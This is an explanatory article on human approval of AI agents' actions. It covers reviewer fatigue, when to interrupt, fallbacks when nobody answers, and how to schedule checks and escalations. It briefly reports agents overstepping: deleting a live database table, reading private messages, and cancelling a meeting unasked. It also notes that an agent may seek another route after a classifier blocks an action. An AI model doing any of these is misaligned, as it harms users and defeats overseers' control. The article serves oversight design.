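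Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This argument is weak because the number of comments depends on how much there is to say about the code as well as how closely the reviewer looked. Better code would draw fewer comments and more approvals from an equally careful reviewer. All four agents in the analysis received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They can reply that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. But a team with more experience may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, and so received better code.

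### Four causes of a falling detection rate

The term "approval fatigue" covers at least four processes, and any of them could help produce a fall like the one among Anthropic's testers.

Habituation comes from repeating the same stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded brain activity and eye movements while people saw security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. It declined much less when their appearance kept changing. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices. Users who saw standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those who saw varied ones continued to heed them at a high rate. This suggests that a request to delete something should look different from a request to run a test.

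People become less vigilant the longer they watch. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 clock test, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps as a two-hour watch went on, and much of the decline came in the first half hour. Shorter watches with breaks between them prevented the decline. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), in a brief summary of later research, reports that detection also declines as the signal becomes rarer.

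However, the signal in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with medical screening, in which an image stays in view until the expert moves on. An approval request also stays until someone answers it, so the clock test applies more directly to a developer who watches an agent's running notes for signs of trouble than to one who answers requests between other jobs.

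Rarity can cause a reviewer to miss things even when she is fresh and has unlimited time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first measured it, people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Part of the explanation, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a newer explanation, that they disengage from the task more often.

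The low-prevalence effect has resisted most attempts to remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed. One was to make people wait before they could respond, as a designer does by disabling the approve button for a few seconds. Another was to film the participants, which improved their detection overall but left rare targets at the same disadvantage. Anthropic's testers could therefore have known they were being evaluated and still been subject to the effect.

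Becker and colleagues had more success with test cases. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments indicated that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and helped most with targets of the same kind. Airports already do something similar with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, though mainly to train and monitor screeners.

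The equivalent for approval requests is a seeded test request. The system might occasionally show the developer a proposal to delete a dummy table that a dummy job still reads, then tell her whether she should have refused. If the findings about letters carry over, these tests would help her notice harmful deletions but do little to help her notice a command that leaks a password. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, with bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Any extra alertness after a visible failure may also be short-lived.

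A reviewer may be tired from lack of sleep rather than from the requests. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, restricted people's sleep to four or six hours a night for two weeks. Their performance on tests of attention and memory worsened day after day, eventually matching that of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They rated themselves sleepier at first, but after that their ratings rose only slightly. Only rest would help a reviewer this short of sleep, and she may not notice that she needs it.

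Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these causes. Researchers would have to vary the layout, the session length, the share of harmful requests, and how rested the reviewer is, one at a time, after, say, the fiftieth request. Habituation and rarity both seem likely to have contributed, since each tester saw a single dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones. Rarity could even explain why detection fell during the session, because testers had to learn from experience that dangerous prompts were uncommon.

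Reviewers catch a much larger share of problem actions when those actions are more common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but it may also have helped that Yan described each action in plain language and that the decisions took under two and a half minutes in total.

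The rest of the experiment does not suggest that fewer requests make people stricter. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions automatically, so participants received ten requests, seven of them overreach, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action and then received about 11 requests each. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who were asked to approve every action.

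That last comparison is not entirely fair, because the third group saw only the actions that their own rules referred back to them. Yan also assigned some later recruits to that group alone. Eighteen requests may also be too few for repetition to do much harm. Even so, the number of requests fell by about 40% in both groups without any gain in detection.

### Repeated alerts in clinics

The problem has a longer record in medicine, where software for prescribing and patient records warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and clinicians override many of these alerts. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. One is that clinicians are overloaded, in which case they should accept fewer alerts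 when they have more work, more complicated work, or more uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is that they become desensitised, in which case they should accept a new kind of alert less often the longer it has been in use.

About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the same year. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload, measured by the number of patients and visits, made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

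This suggests that repeated requests could matter more for the developer than a busy day. If she has already told the agent that it may run the tests, asking her again teaches her that requests are not worth reading. Removing duplicates would then be a better first step than limiting the total number of requests.

But the clinical data are observational. Patients who trigger five reminders in one visit tend to have more health problems, and a doctor may sensibly put off the fifth. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so acceptance doesn't measure good judgement here, just as approval doesn't in Claude Code. The study also does not rule out the habituation that Vance and colleagues observed, because a response that fades during the day and partly recovers overnight might not appear as a steady decline over months.

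### The dispute over decision fatigue

A popular explanation of careless approval is that making decisions uses up some mental resource, so people fall back on the easiest option after making many decisions. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Refusing parole was the easy option because it left things as they were.

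In *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to succeed no matter when a judge heard them. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, raised a different problem, which is that favourable rulings took longer than refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case shortly before a break will therefore end the session with quick refusals, however alert she is. His simulations showed that such planning could produce a substantial part of the drop in favourable rulings.

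Ego depletion, the theory behind decision fatigue that self-control runs down with use, has also lost support. In a project led by Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. A later project by Vohs and colleagues (2021), with 36 laboratories, also found very little effect.

Field evidence for decision fatigue has also weakened. In 2019, a Swedish group reported that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled fewer operations for patients they saw late in a shift. Members of that group then took part in a larger study with a plan registered in advance, *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025). It examined medical judgements at a national telephone health service, where the order of callers is much closer to random than that of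 parole cases. The data favoured the conclusion that decision fatigue had no effect.

This weakens one argument for limiting requests, that each approval reduces the developer's capacity for the next. Models such as the simulated fatiguing reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) are based on that assumption. However, helpline nurses hear a different problem in every call, and many callers need care, whereas a reviewer may see hundreds of nearly identical prompts, very few of them harmful. She could become less careful because she habituates to the prompts or because harmful ones are rare, even if decision fatigue does not exist, and lost sleep would impair her in any case.

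### The effort of checking

Requests also differ in how much work they take to answer. Guangrui Fan and colleagues presented a study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, in which 60 people worked on three Python tasks. According to a summary, CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, the researchers compared inline suggestions, a chat assistant, structured prompting and no AI, using the same language model throughout. With AI assistance, people had a lower workload, finished faster and produced more correct code.

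Stress and fatigue nevertheless rose from one task to the next. Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load" from failed attempts, the time until code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches, and it statistically accounted for part of the rise. This doesn't show that checking caused the fatigue, because the researchers measured the load but did not experimentally vary it. Someone who struggles with a task will probably have more failures and pauses as well as more stress.

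By contrast, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when developers had to understand existing code. This held for small and large pieces of code and at every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that developers still have to do the original task and must also compare the assistant's output with their own understanding. Both findings may be right, since an assistant that writes code takes over some of the work, but a developer who is given an explanation still has to understand the code.

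An approval request is more like the second situation, because the developer has to compare the command with what she wanted. Counting requests doesn't measure this effort. Twenty requests to run a test may take her less effort than one that requires her to trace a database connection, but a daily cap would count that one request as a twentieth of their load.

### Users who stop approving each step

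Over weeks and months, many people change their settings to stop repeated requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. For 43% of users, the rule covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

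*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these cases. In 31, the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files, so some reports involved both problems. Incident reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. They do show that a large number of requests can cause harm even when no one answers any of them carelessly.

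Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

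The setting itself may explain part of the increase. A developer who approves each step can redirect the agent when it asks, so she has less need to interrupt it. Developers also often seem to interrupt for reasons other than safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic's data do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

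Interview studies suggest other reasons why people review less. People in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were in a hurry or had little at stake, and some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that a software practitioner who keeps approving may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Switching from approving actions to interrupting them is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, as most are. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls made through its public API appeared irreversible. Deleting the bookings table from a live database that has no backup is irreversible, and an interruption can come too late to prevent it, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

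## Whether to ask now or wait

When the agent proposes to delete the table, the software can interrupt the developer while she is comparing her five values, or it can hold the request until her test run ends. With a single request pending, the choice depends on whether the benefit to her of waiting outweighs the harm from the delay.

### Putting a price on an interruption

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel at Microsoft applied decision theory to this problem. They proposed that software should alert a computer user only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting her, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

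Software cannot observe attention directly, so their method assigns probabilities to states such as focused writing, browsing or a meeting. The evidence includes the user's calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, and mouse and keyboard activity. Each state has its own cost of interruption, and the expected cost is the average of these, weighted by probability. If there is a 75% chance that the developer is deep in the payments code, where an alert costs her $6, and a 25% chance that she is between tasks, where it costs $2, the expected cost is $5. Such figures can come from asking people what they would pay to avoid an alert in each situation.

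The benefit of an alert is the delay it prevents. If the developer would check the agent's window unprompted in ten minutes, and each idle minute costs $2, alerting her now saves $20 and the interruption costs $5, for a net benefit of $15. But if her test run ends in one minute, alerting her then saves $18 and costs only $2, for a slightly better net benefit of $16.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel focused mainly on email alerts, which are useful because the user learns something sooner. With an approval request, the developer also has to make a good decision, so when to ask should depend partly on how likely the developer is to refuse a harmful deletion at that moment.

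### How soon busy people become free

A system that delays requests needs an estimate of how long it will wait for a better moment. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied this question for bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. Under this policy, software holds an alert while the user is busy and delivers it when she becomes free, or after a set maximum wait if she stays busy.

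Logs from 113 people at Microsoft, including 25 software developers, recorded 4,803 busy spells over three working days. Each person had written rules defining when they were busy, based on their computer activity and on conversation near the computer. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

The researchers describe these durations as an upper bound on the wait, since an alert can arrive partway through a spell. That is true of any single spell, but a request that arrives at a random busy moment is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one. The average wait therefore depends on how much the spells vary. With a mean of 43.12 seconds and a standard deviation of 51.79, it comes to

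(43.12² + 51.79²) / (2 × 43.12) ≈ 53 seconds

which is longer than the average spell. The same correction applies to the paper's data on two employees filmed in their offices, whose high-cost spells averaged 21 and 202 seconds. The researchers halved these figures to estimate the wait, which is right only if all of a person's spells are equally long.

They also compared a week of two employees' email with logs of when each was busy. A maximum wait of four minutes would have reduced the alerts that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. This calculation from past records does not show how people respond to delayed alerts. The logs also do not show when people were ready to make a careful decision. For example, a developer who switches briefly to her calendar might count as free under her own rules while still trying to remember five values.

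### A rule for one request

The comparison for an approval request needs five quantities. Let π be the probability that the proposed action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, d the detection rate, I the cost of the interruption, and c the cost of each minute's delay. Asking at a given moment has an expected cost of πL(1 − d) + I, because a harmful action causes a loss only if the reviewer approves it. Asking later adds c for every minute of waiting. Waiting is therefore better if

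πL(d_later − d_now) + (I_now − I_later) > c × expected wait

As an invented example, suppose the deletion has a 2% chance of being harmful and a harmful deletion would cost $5,000, so πL is $100. The developer would refuse 50% of harmful deletions if asked mid-task and 80% if asked at a breakpoint. Interrupting her costs $5 mid-task and $2 at a breakpoint, and an idle agent costs $2 a minute. Waiting for a breakpoint therefore gains $30 from better detection and $3 from a cheaper interruption. It is worthwhile if the expected wait is under 16.5 minutes, the time it takes for the idle agent to cost $33.

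Most of that gain comes from the assumption about detection, which has the least evidence. If the detection rate does not change, the gain is only $3, and waiting is worthwhile for a minute and a half at most. A 53-second wait, as in the Microsoft logs, would cost about $1.80 and still be worthwhile. A 202-second wait would cost about $6.70, so detection would have to improve by roughly four percentage points to justify it. For a routine command with an expected loss of ten cents, better detection is worth almost nothing, and the only good reason to wait is to protect the developer's concentration.

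The rule leaves out harmless actions that she refuses by mistake. If she becomes stricter at breakpoints and refuses an extra 5% of harmless deletions, and each wrong refusal costs $30 in later work, the gain falls by about $1.50. Her memory of the agent's task may also fade while the request waits, and then her detection rate at the next breakpoint will depend on how long the wait is.

How much a delay matters depends on what else the agent can do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They find that an agent with other work may be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while the work continues. For the deletion, this favours showing the developer a badge early, which she can open when ready,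 and interrupting her only if the agent runs out of other work.

In the same model, an agent can keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's code shows which programs read the table, and that each search finds this information half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds 30% of the time, but after two failures the third succeeds only about 14% of the time. An agent cannot give itself permission by searching, but if it finds the invoicing job, it can drop the deletion so that the developer doesn't have to answer the request. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answer is always correct, so their model cannot show whether waiting would improve the answer.

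### When a time limit helps

It may seem sensible to wait for a breakpoint but set a limit, such as ten minutes. If breakpoints arrive at a constant rate, though, a limit never improves the result. Let λ be that rate per minute, B the limit, and G the gain from reaching a breakpoint. The developer reaches one before the limit with probability 1 − e^(−λB), and the average wait is that probability divided by λ. Compared with asking immediately, the net gain is

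(1 − e^(−λB))(G − c/λ)

The limit affects only the first factor, which is never negative and grows with B. The second factor determines whether waiting is worthwhile. The table uses the earlier figures, with G at $33 and c at $2.

| Longest wait | Net gain if breakpoints come every 10 minutes on average | Net gain if they come every 20 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $5.10 | −$1.50 |
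| 20 minutes | $11.20 | −$4.40 |
| No limit | $13.00 | −$7.00 |

At a constant rate, the prospects after ten minutes of waiting are the same as at the start, so waiting is still worthwhile if it was worthwhile at first. A limit on waiting therefore loses part of the gain in one column, and in the other it only reduces a loss that the system could have avoided by asking immediately.

*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) gives a more general result. Applied to the example, it compares the cost of another minute's delay with λG, the expected gain from waiting that minute. If breakpoints come every ten minutes on average, λG is $3.30 a minute, which exceeds the $2 cost of delay. A limit on waiting makes sense only if the balance between the two changes during the wait.

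A deadline can cause such a change. Suppose a software release at noon depends on the clean-up, and every minute after noon costs $10. The system should wait for a breakpoint until noon, then ask if none has come. Achlioptas and Horvitz analyse costs that rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off, as they might once the release has failed and further delay does little more damage. The system then has to compare asking at the deadline with waiting until the developer is free. Their procedure assumes that delay costs little at first. If delay is already expensive when the request arrives, the system also has to consider asking immediately.

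A limit also helps if breakpoints become less likely as time passes. There is some sign of this in the Microsoft logs, where the standard deviation of the busy spells is larger than their mean. The two would be equal if the rate were constant. Not knowing whether the developer is in a two-minute conversation or a two-hour meeting has a similar effect, because the meeting becomes more likely with every minute she stays busy. With the figures above, the system should stop waiting once the rate of breakpoints falls below one every 16.5 minutes.

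### Actions that cannot be held

Some harms grow while the request waits. Suppose the agent has found the fault that charges customers twice and wants to switch off one of the payment processes. Delay costs $2 a minute now, and this doubles every ten minutes as more customers arrive. The cost passes $3.30 a minute after about seven minutes, so the system should wait no longer than that for a breakpoint.

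If an intruder is copying customer records and the agent proposes to cut the connection, any delay may do too much harm, so the system should ask immediately, however busy the developer is. If even her fastest answer would come too late, she has to decide in advance whether the agent may cut such connections without asking.

The opposite problem is a reviewer who never becomes free. A system built on the assumption that a breakpoint comes every ten minutes will wait indefinitely for a developer who has gone home. Because its estimate of her availability can be wrong, a practical system needs a time limit even where the formula gives none. When the limit expires, the request appears on her screen, but she may not be there to see it.

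### Takeover requests in automated driving

Research on automated driving offers the best evidence on requests with a hard deadline. A car with conditional automation drives itself under some conditions, and the driver may then read or watch a film. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it asks the driver to take over. The request can't wait for a convenient moment, so designers have to decide how much warning to give.

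*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to intervene, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more warning, which isn't necessarily bad, since an earlier review of eleven studies associated longer warnings with better takeovers. Less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, according to that review, and ten seconds is adequate, according to another.

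An average is a poor basis for choosing the warning time. In their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang stress that the figures are group means, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to relate warning time to how well drivers take over from an automated vehicle. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact. Beyond a certain point, more time doesn't make takeovers safer, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The review recommends a warning equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies used for this calculation, the takeover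 time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, so most of the warning was for what the driver does after taking control.

The same team tested the buffer in a simulator (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025). Each of 57 drivers took control nine times, in different traffic and with memory tasks of varying difficulty, always with seven seconds' warning. Performance levelled off when drivers had about five or six seconds left after taking control. But because the warning never changed, the drivers with more time left were those who had reacted faster, perhaps because they were more skilled or in an easier situation. The researchers would have had to vary the warning to find out whether a longer one helps. Drivers generally said they wanted more than seven seconds, although none had an accident.

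The main lesson for approval requests is to subtract the reviewer's response time from the deadline. Suppose the developer must decide by noon, and checking the database connection usually takes her three minutes but sometimes ten. A request at 11:57 would rush her if the check ran long, while one at 11:45 would leave a margin even for a slow check. Asking at nine in the morning might teach her that such requests can wait. Liang and colleagues also describe two-stage warnings, in which an early signal lets the driver prepare and a later one requires action. The developer could similarly receive a quiet notice at 11:30 and the blocking request at 11:45.

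The experiments can't show whether extra time improves the detection rate, because a driver who receives a takeover request almost always has to take over, whereas the developer has to work out whether to approve the request.

### When nobody answers

An agent that asks for approval needs something safe to do if no answer comes, just as a car that has requested a takeover can slow down while it waits for the driver. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, an early office system whose designers chose this fallback badly. The system gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant that could reschedule meetings. At first, an assistant that needed a decision from its user waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The designers then let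 assistants decide for themselves after five minutes without a reply, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, applying a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a planned sequence of steps. An assistant might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time for a reply, and then decide for itself or ask someone else. It chose the sequence by weighing the chance of a reply at each moment, how good each possible decision-maker's judgement was, and the disruption from keeping others waiting. Users could also forbid particular actions. The researchers used the system for over six months and, by their own assessment, it consistently made sensible decisions.

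Silence should never count as approval for the deletion, but there are several other options. The table compares their expected costs using the earlier figures, assuming that refusing a harmless deletion costs $30 in later work and that a colleague who doesn't know the task would catch 55% of harmful deletions. It leaves out harmless deletions that a reviewer refuses by mistake.

| Option | Expected cost |
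|---|---|
| Delete the table without asking | $100 |
| Ask the busy developer now | $55 |
| Ask a colleague who is free | $47 |
| Keep the agent idle for ten minutes, then ask the developer at a breakpoint | $42 |
| Refuse | $29 |
| Postpone the deletion, continue with other work, and ask the developer at a breakpoint | $22 |

The waiting rule only compares asking now with asking later, so it leaves out refusing the action, which can be better than asking the developer while she is busy. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that includes this option. For each proposed action, the system either carries it out, asks a person, or refuses it.

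Refusal works only if leaving the action undone is safe. If the server's disk is nearly full and deleting the table would free space, refusing could cost far more than $30. The agent might also look for another way to do the same thing, as Claude Code does after its classifier blocks an action. The software should tell the agent that the deletion is not allowed until someone answers, and block other ways of doing it.

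Postponing the deletion causes the least disruption here because the agent has other work and can leave the table alone. Waiting would be much riskier if the agent had already moved half of the table's rows elsewhere, since the invoicing job might then read incomplete data. The agent should request approval before starting a sequence of steps that it can't safely interrupt. Passing the request to a colleague makes more sense when the developer is away for the day, especially if the request explains the task well enough for someone else to judge it.

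Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for how an agent pauses for human review, what it shows the reviewer, and how it resumes. Each product's designers have to decide what happens when nobody answers or when an answer comes late. If the developer approves the deletion three hours after the agent asked, the software should first check again whether any program reads the table.

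## How many requests to send and where to place them

The rule for a single request considers each action on its own, but an agent that tidies a database proposes many actions in an afternoon. An error in an early step can spoil the steps built on it, so one well-placed request can protect several steps. The requests also go to the same reviewer, and earlier ones may make the reviewer slower or less careful with later ones. Most models of the problem include only one of these effects.

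### Checks along a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as planning a trip or editing an image. In most of the 40 trials, people checked the final screen against what they wanted, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose any problem, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from the step that went wrong. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which is how most current agents work.

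The researchers turned this cycle into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if the system places all later checks as well as possible. Diagnosis covers the steps from i + 1 to m, because the user inspects them one by one. Redoing covers the steps from m to j, because the model assumes that everything after the first error is wrong too. Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end, where there is always a check. At each earlier step, it uses the results for later steps to find the best next check.

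A two-step task shows the trade-off. Let each step succeed with probability p, and let confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. Correction time drops out because the user has to correct every error whenever she finds it. Once the first step is verified, the remaining time V satisfies V = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + V), since a failure costs one unit to find, one to redo, and then another check. This gives V = (3 − 2p)/p. The two possible schedules then take

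- with a check after each step, (6 − 4p)/p
- with one check at the end, (7 − 5p − p²)/p

The early check saves time only if p² + p is less than 1, or p is below about 0.62. At p = 0.5, the schedule with the early check takes 8 units and the other takes 8.5. At p = 0.9, the early check lengthens the schedule from about 1.9 units to 2.7.

That threshold depends on how many units it takes to redo a step and to check one. If a step takes five units to redo, the early check is worthwhile up to p = 0.85. If each check takes three units, perhaps because it interrupts other work, the early check is worthwhile only when p is below 0.30. Longer tasks favour earlier checks, because an early error spoils more work. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that it was best to check nearly every step when p was 0.70 or less, and only once, at the end, when p was 0.99. When they made four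 steps in the middle less reliable, the best schedule had more checks there.

In a test of the schedules, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. With the model's checks, the average time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, a 13.54% drop, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The average confirmation was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

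The saving depended on where the error occurred. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Some evidence suggests that agents' errors tend to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of 95 failures in multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. However, a language model did the tracing and was told to record the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which favours early origins.

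The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. A simple rule, such as checking every four steps, might have saved as much time. Most of the measured time (78%) was spent waiting for the agent. A developer who works on payments while she waits loses less when the agent has to redo a step, but more from each extra interruption.

The more serious problem for approval requests is that, in the model, the user always finds the error when she checks. In the first study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. The second study measured time and had an error in six of every seven tasks, so it can't show how well people would catch a rare one. Missing an error at a check may even do more harm than not checking,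 because the model then treats all earlier steps as correct and leaves them out of later searches.

These checks also review steps after they are finished, which is too late to prevent the deletion of a table that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The developer's system could therefore always ask for approval before a deletion and use the model to place checks among the reversible steps.

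### How much to escalate

The checkpoint model puts no limit on how many questions a person can answer well. Emre Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* is built around such a limit. A guard, which is software that screens an agent's actions, gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. After ℓ requests, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

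r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. With C = 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

The simulation uses 125 coding actions, 83 of which count as dangerous. The set was chosen to include many hard cases. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Raising the escalation rate reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's.

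| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, the reviewer let fewer dangerous actions through when the guard decided roughly a third of the cases itself. Without fatigue, however, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty when a missed forbidden action counted 50 times as much as a false alarm.

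Escalating only some actions comes out safest because of the assumed curve. If the reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions no matter how many requests she had answered, escalating everything would be safest. Turan says the curve is an assumption that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so it is unrealistic to assume that a reviewer starts out catching all of them. The labels are also open to dispute, since one person assigned them. Of the 83 actions labeled "dangerous", 52 call for approval rather than a ban, such as discarding unsaved work, and many of those could be fine to approve after a proper look.

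If the curve were right, we could use it to estimate when an extra request is worth sending. Adding one at the start of a long day pushes every later request down one place. Together, the later requests lose a place where the reviewer is fully reliable and gain one where she catches only 20% of harmful actions. If 2% of the later requests are harmful, she catches 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 fewer harmful actions on average. Assuming all harms are equally serious, the extra request is worth sending only if it has at least a 1.6% chance of being harmful. Adding a request at the end of the day pushes nothing down, but she would have only a 20% chance of catching a harmful action there.

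This calculation assumes that the number of requests causes the whole decline, but time at work or the rarity of harmful actions may explain part of it. A designer therefore can't take 64%, or any other fixed rate, from the simulation.

### Gaps between requests

In Turan's model, the reviewer never recovers, so the only way to protect her is to ask less. Engineers who study people operating drones and similar systems have modelled recovery as part of a queue. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe the operator by a number x between 0 and 1 that reflects how busy she has been recently:

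dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here b is 1 while she works on a task and 0 while she is idle, and τ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. If τ is an hour and x starts at 0.5, half an hour of continuous work raises x to about 0.70, and half an hour's rest then lowers it to about 0.42.

The time the reviewer needs for a task depends on x, which reflects how busy she has been, when she starts it. Savla and Frazzoli draw on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a generalisation from psychology that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. In an earlier experiment, they found that service time followed a U-shape, with people working more slowly after being nearly idle or very busy than after a moderate workload.

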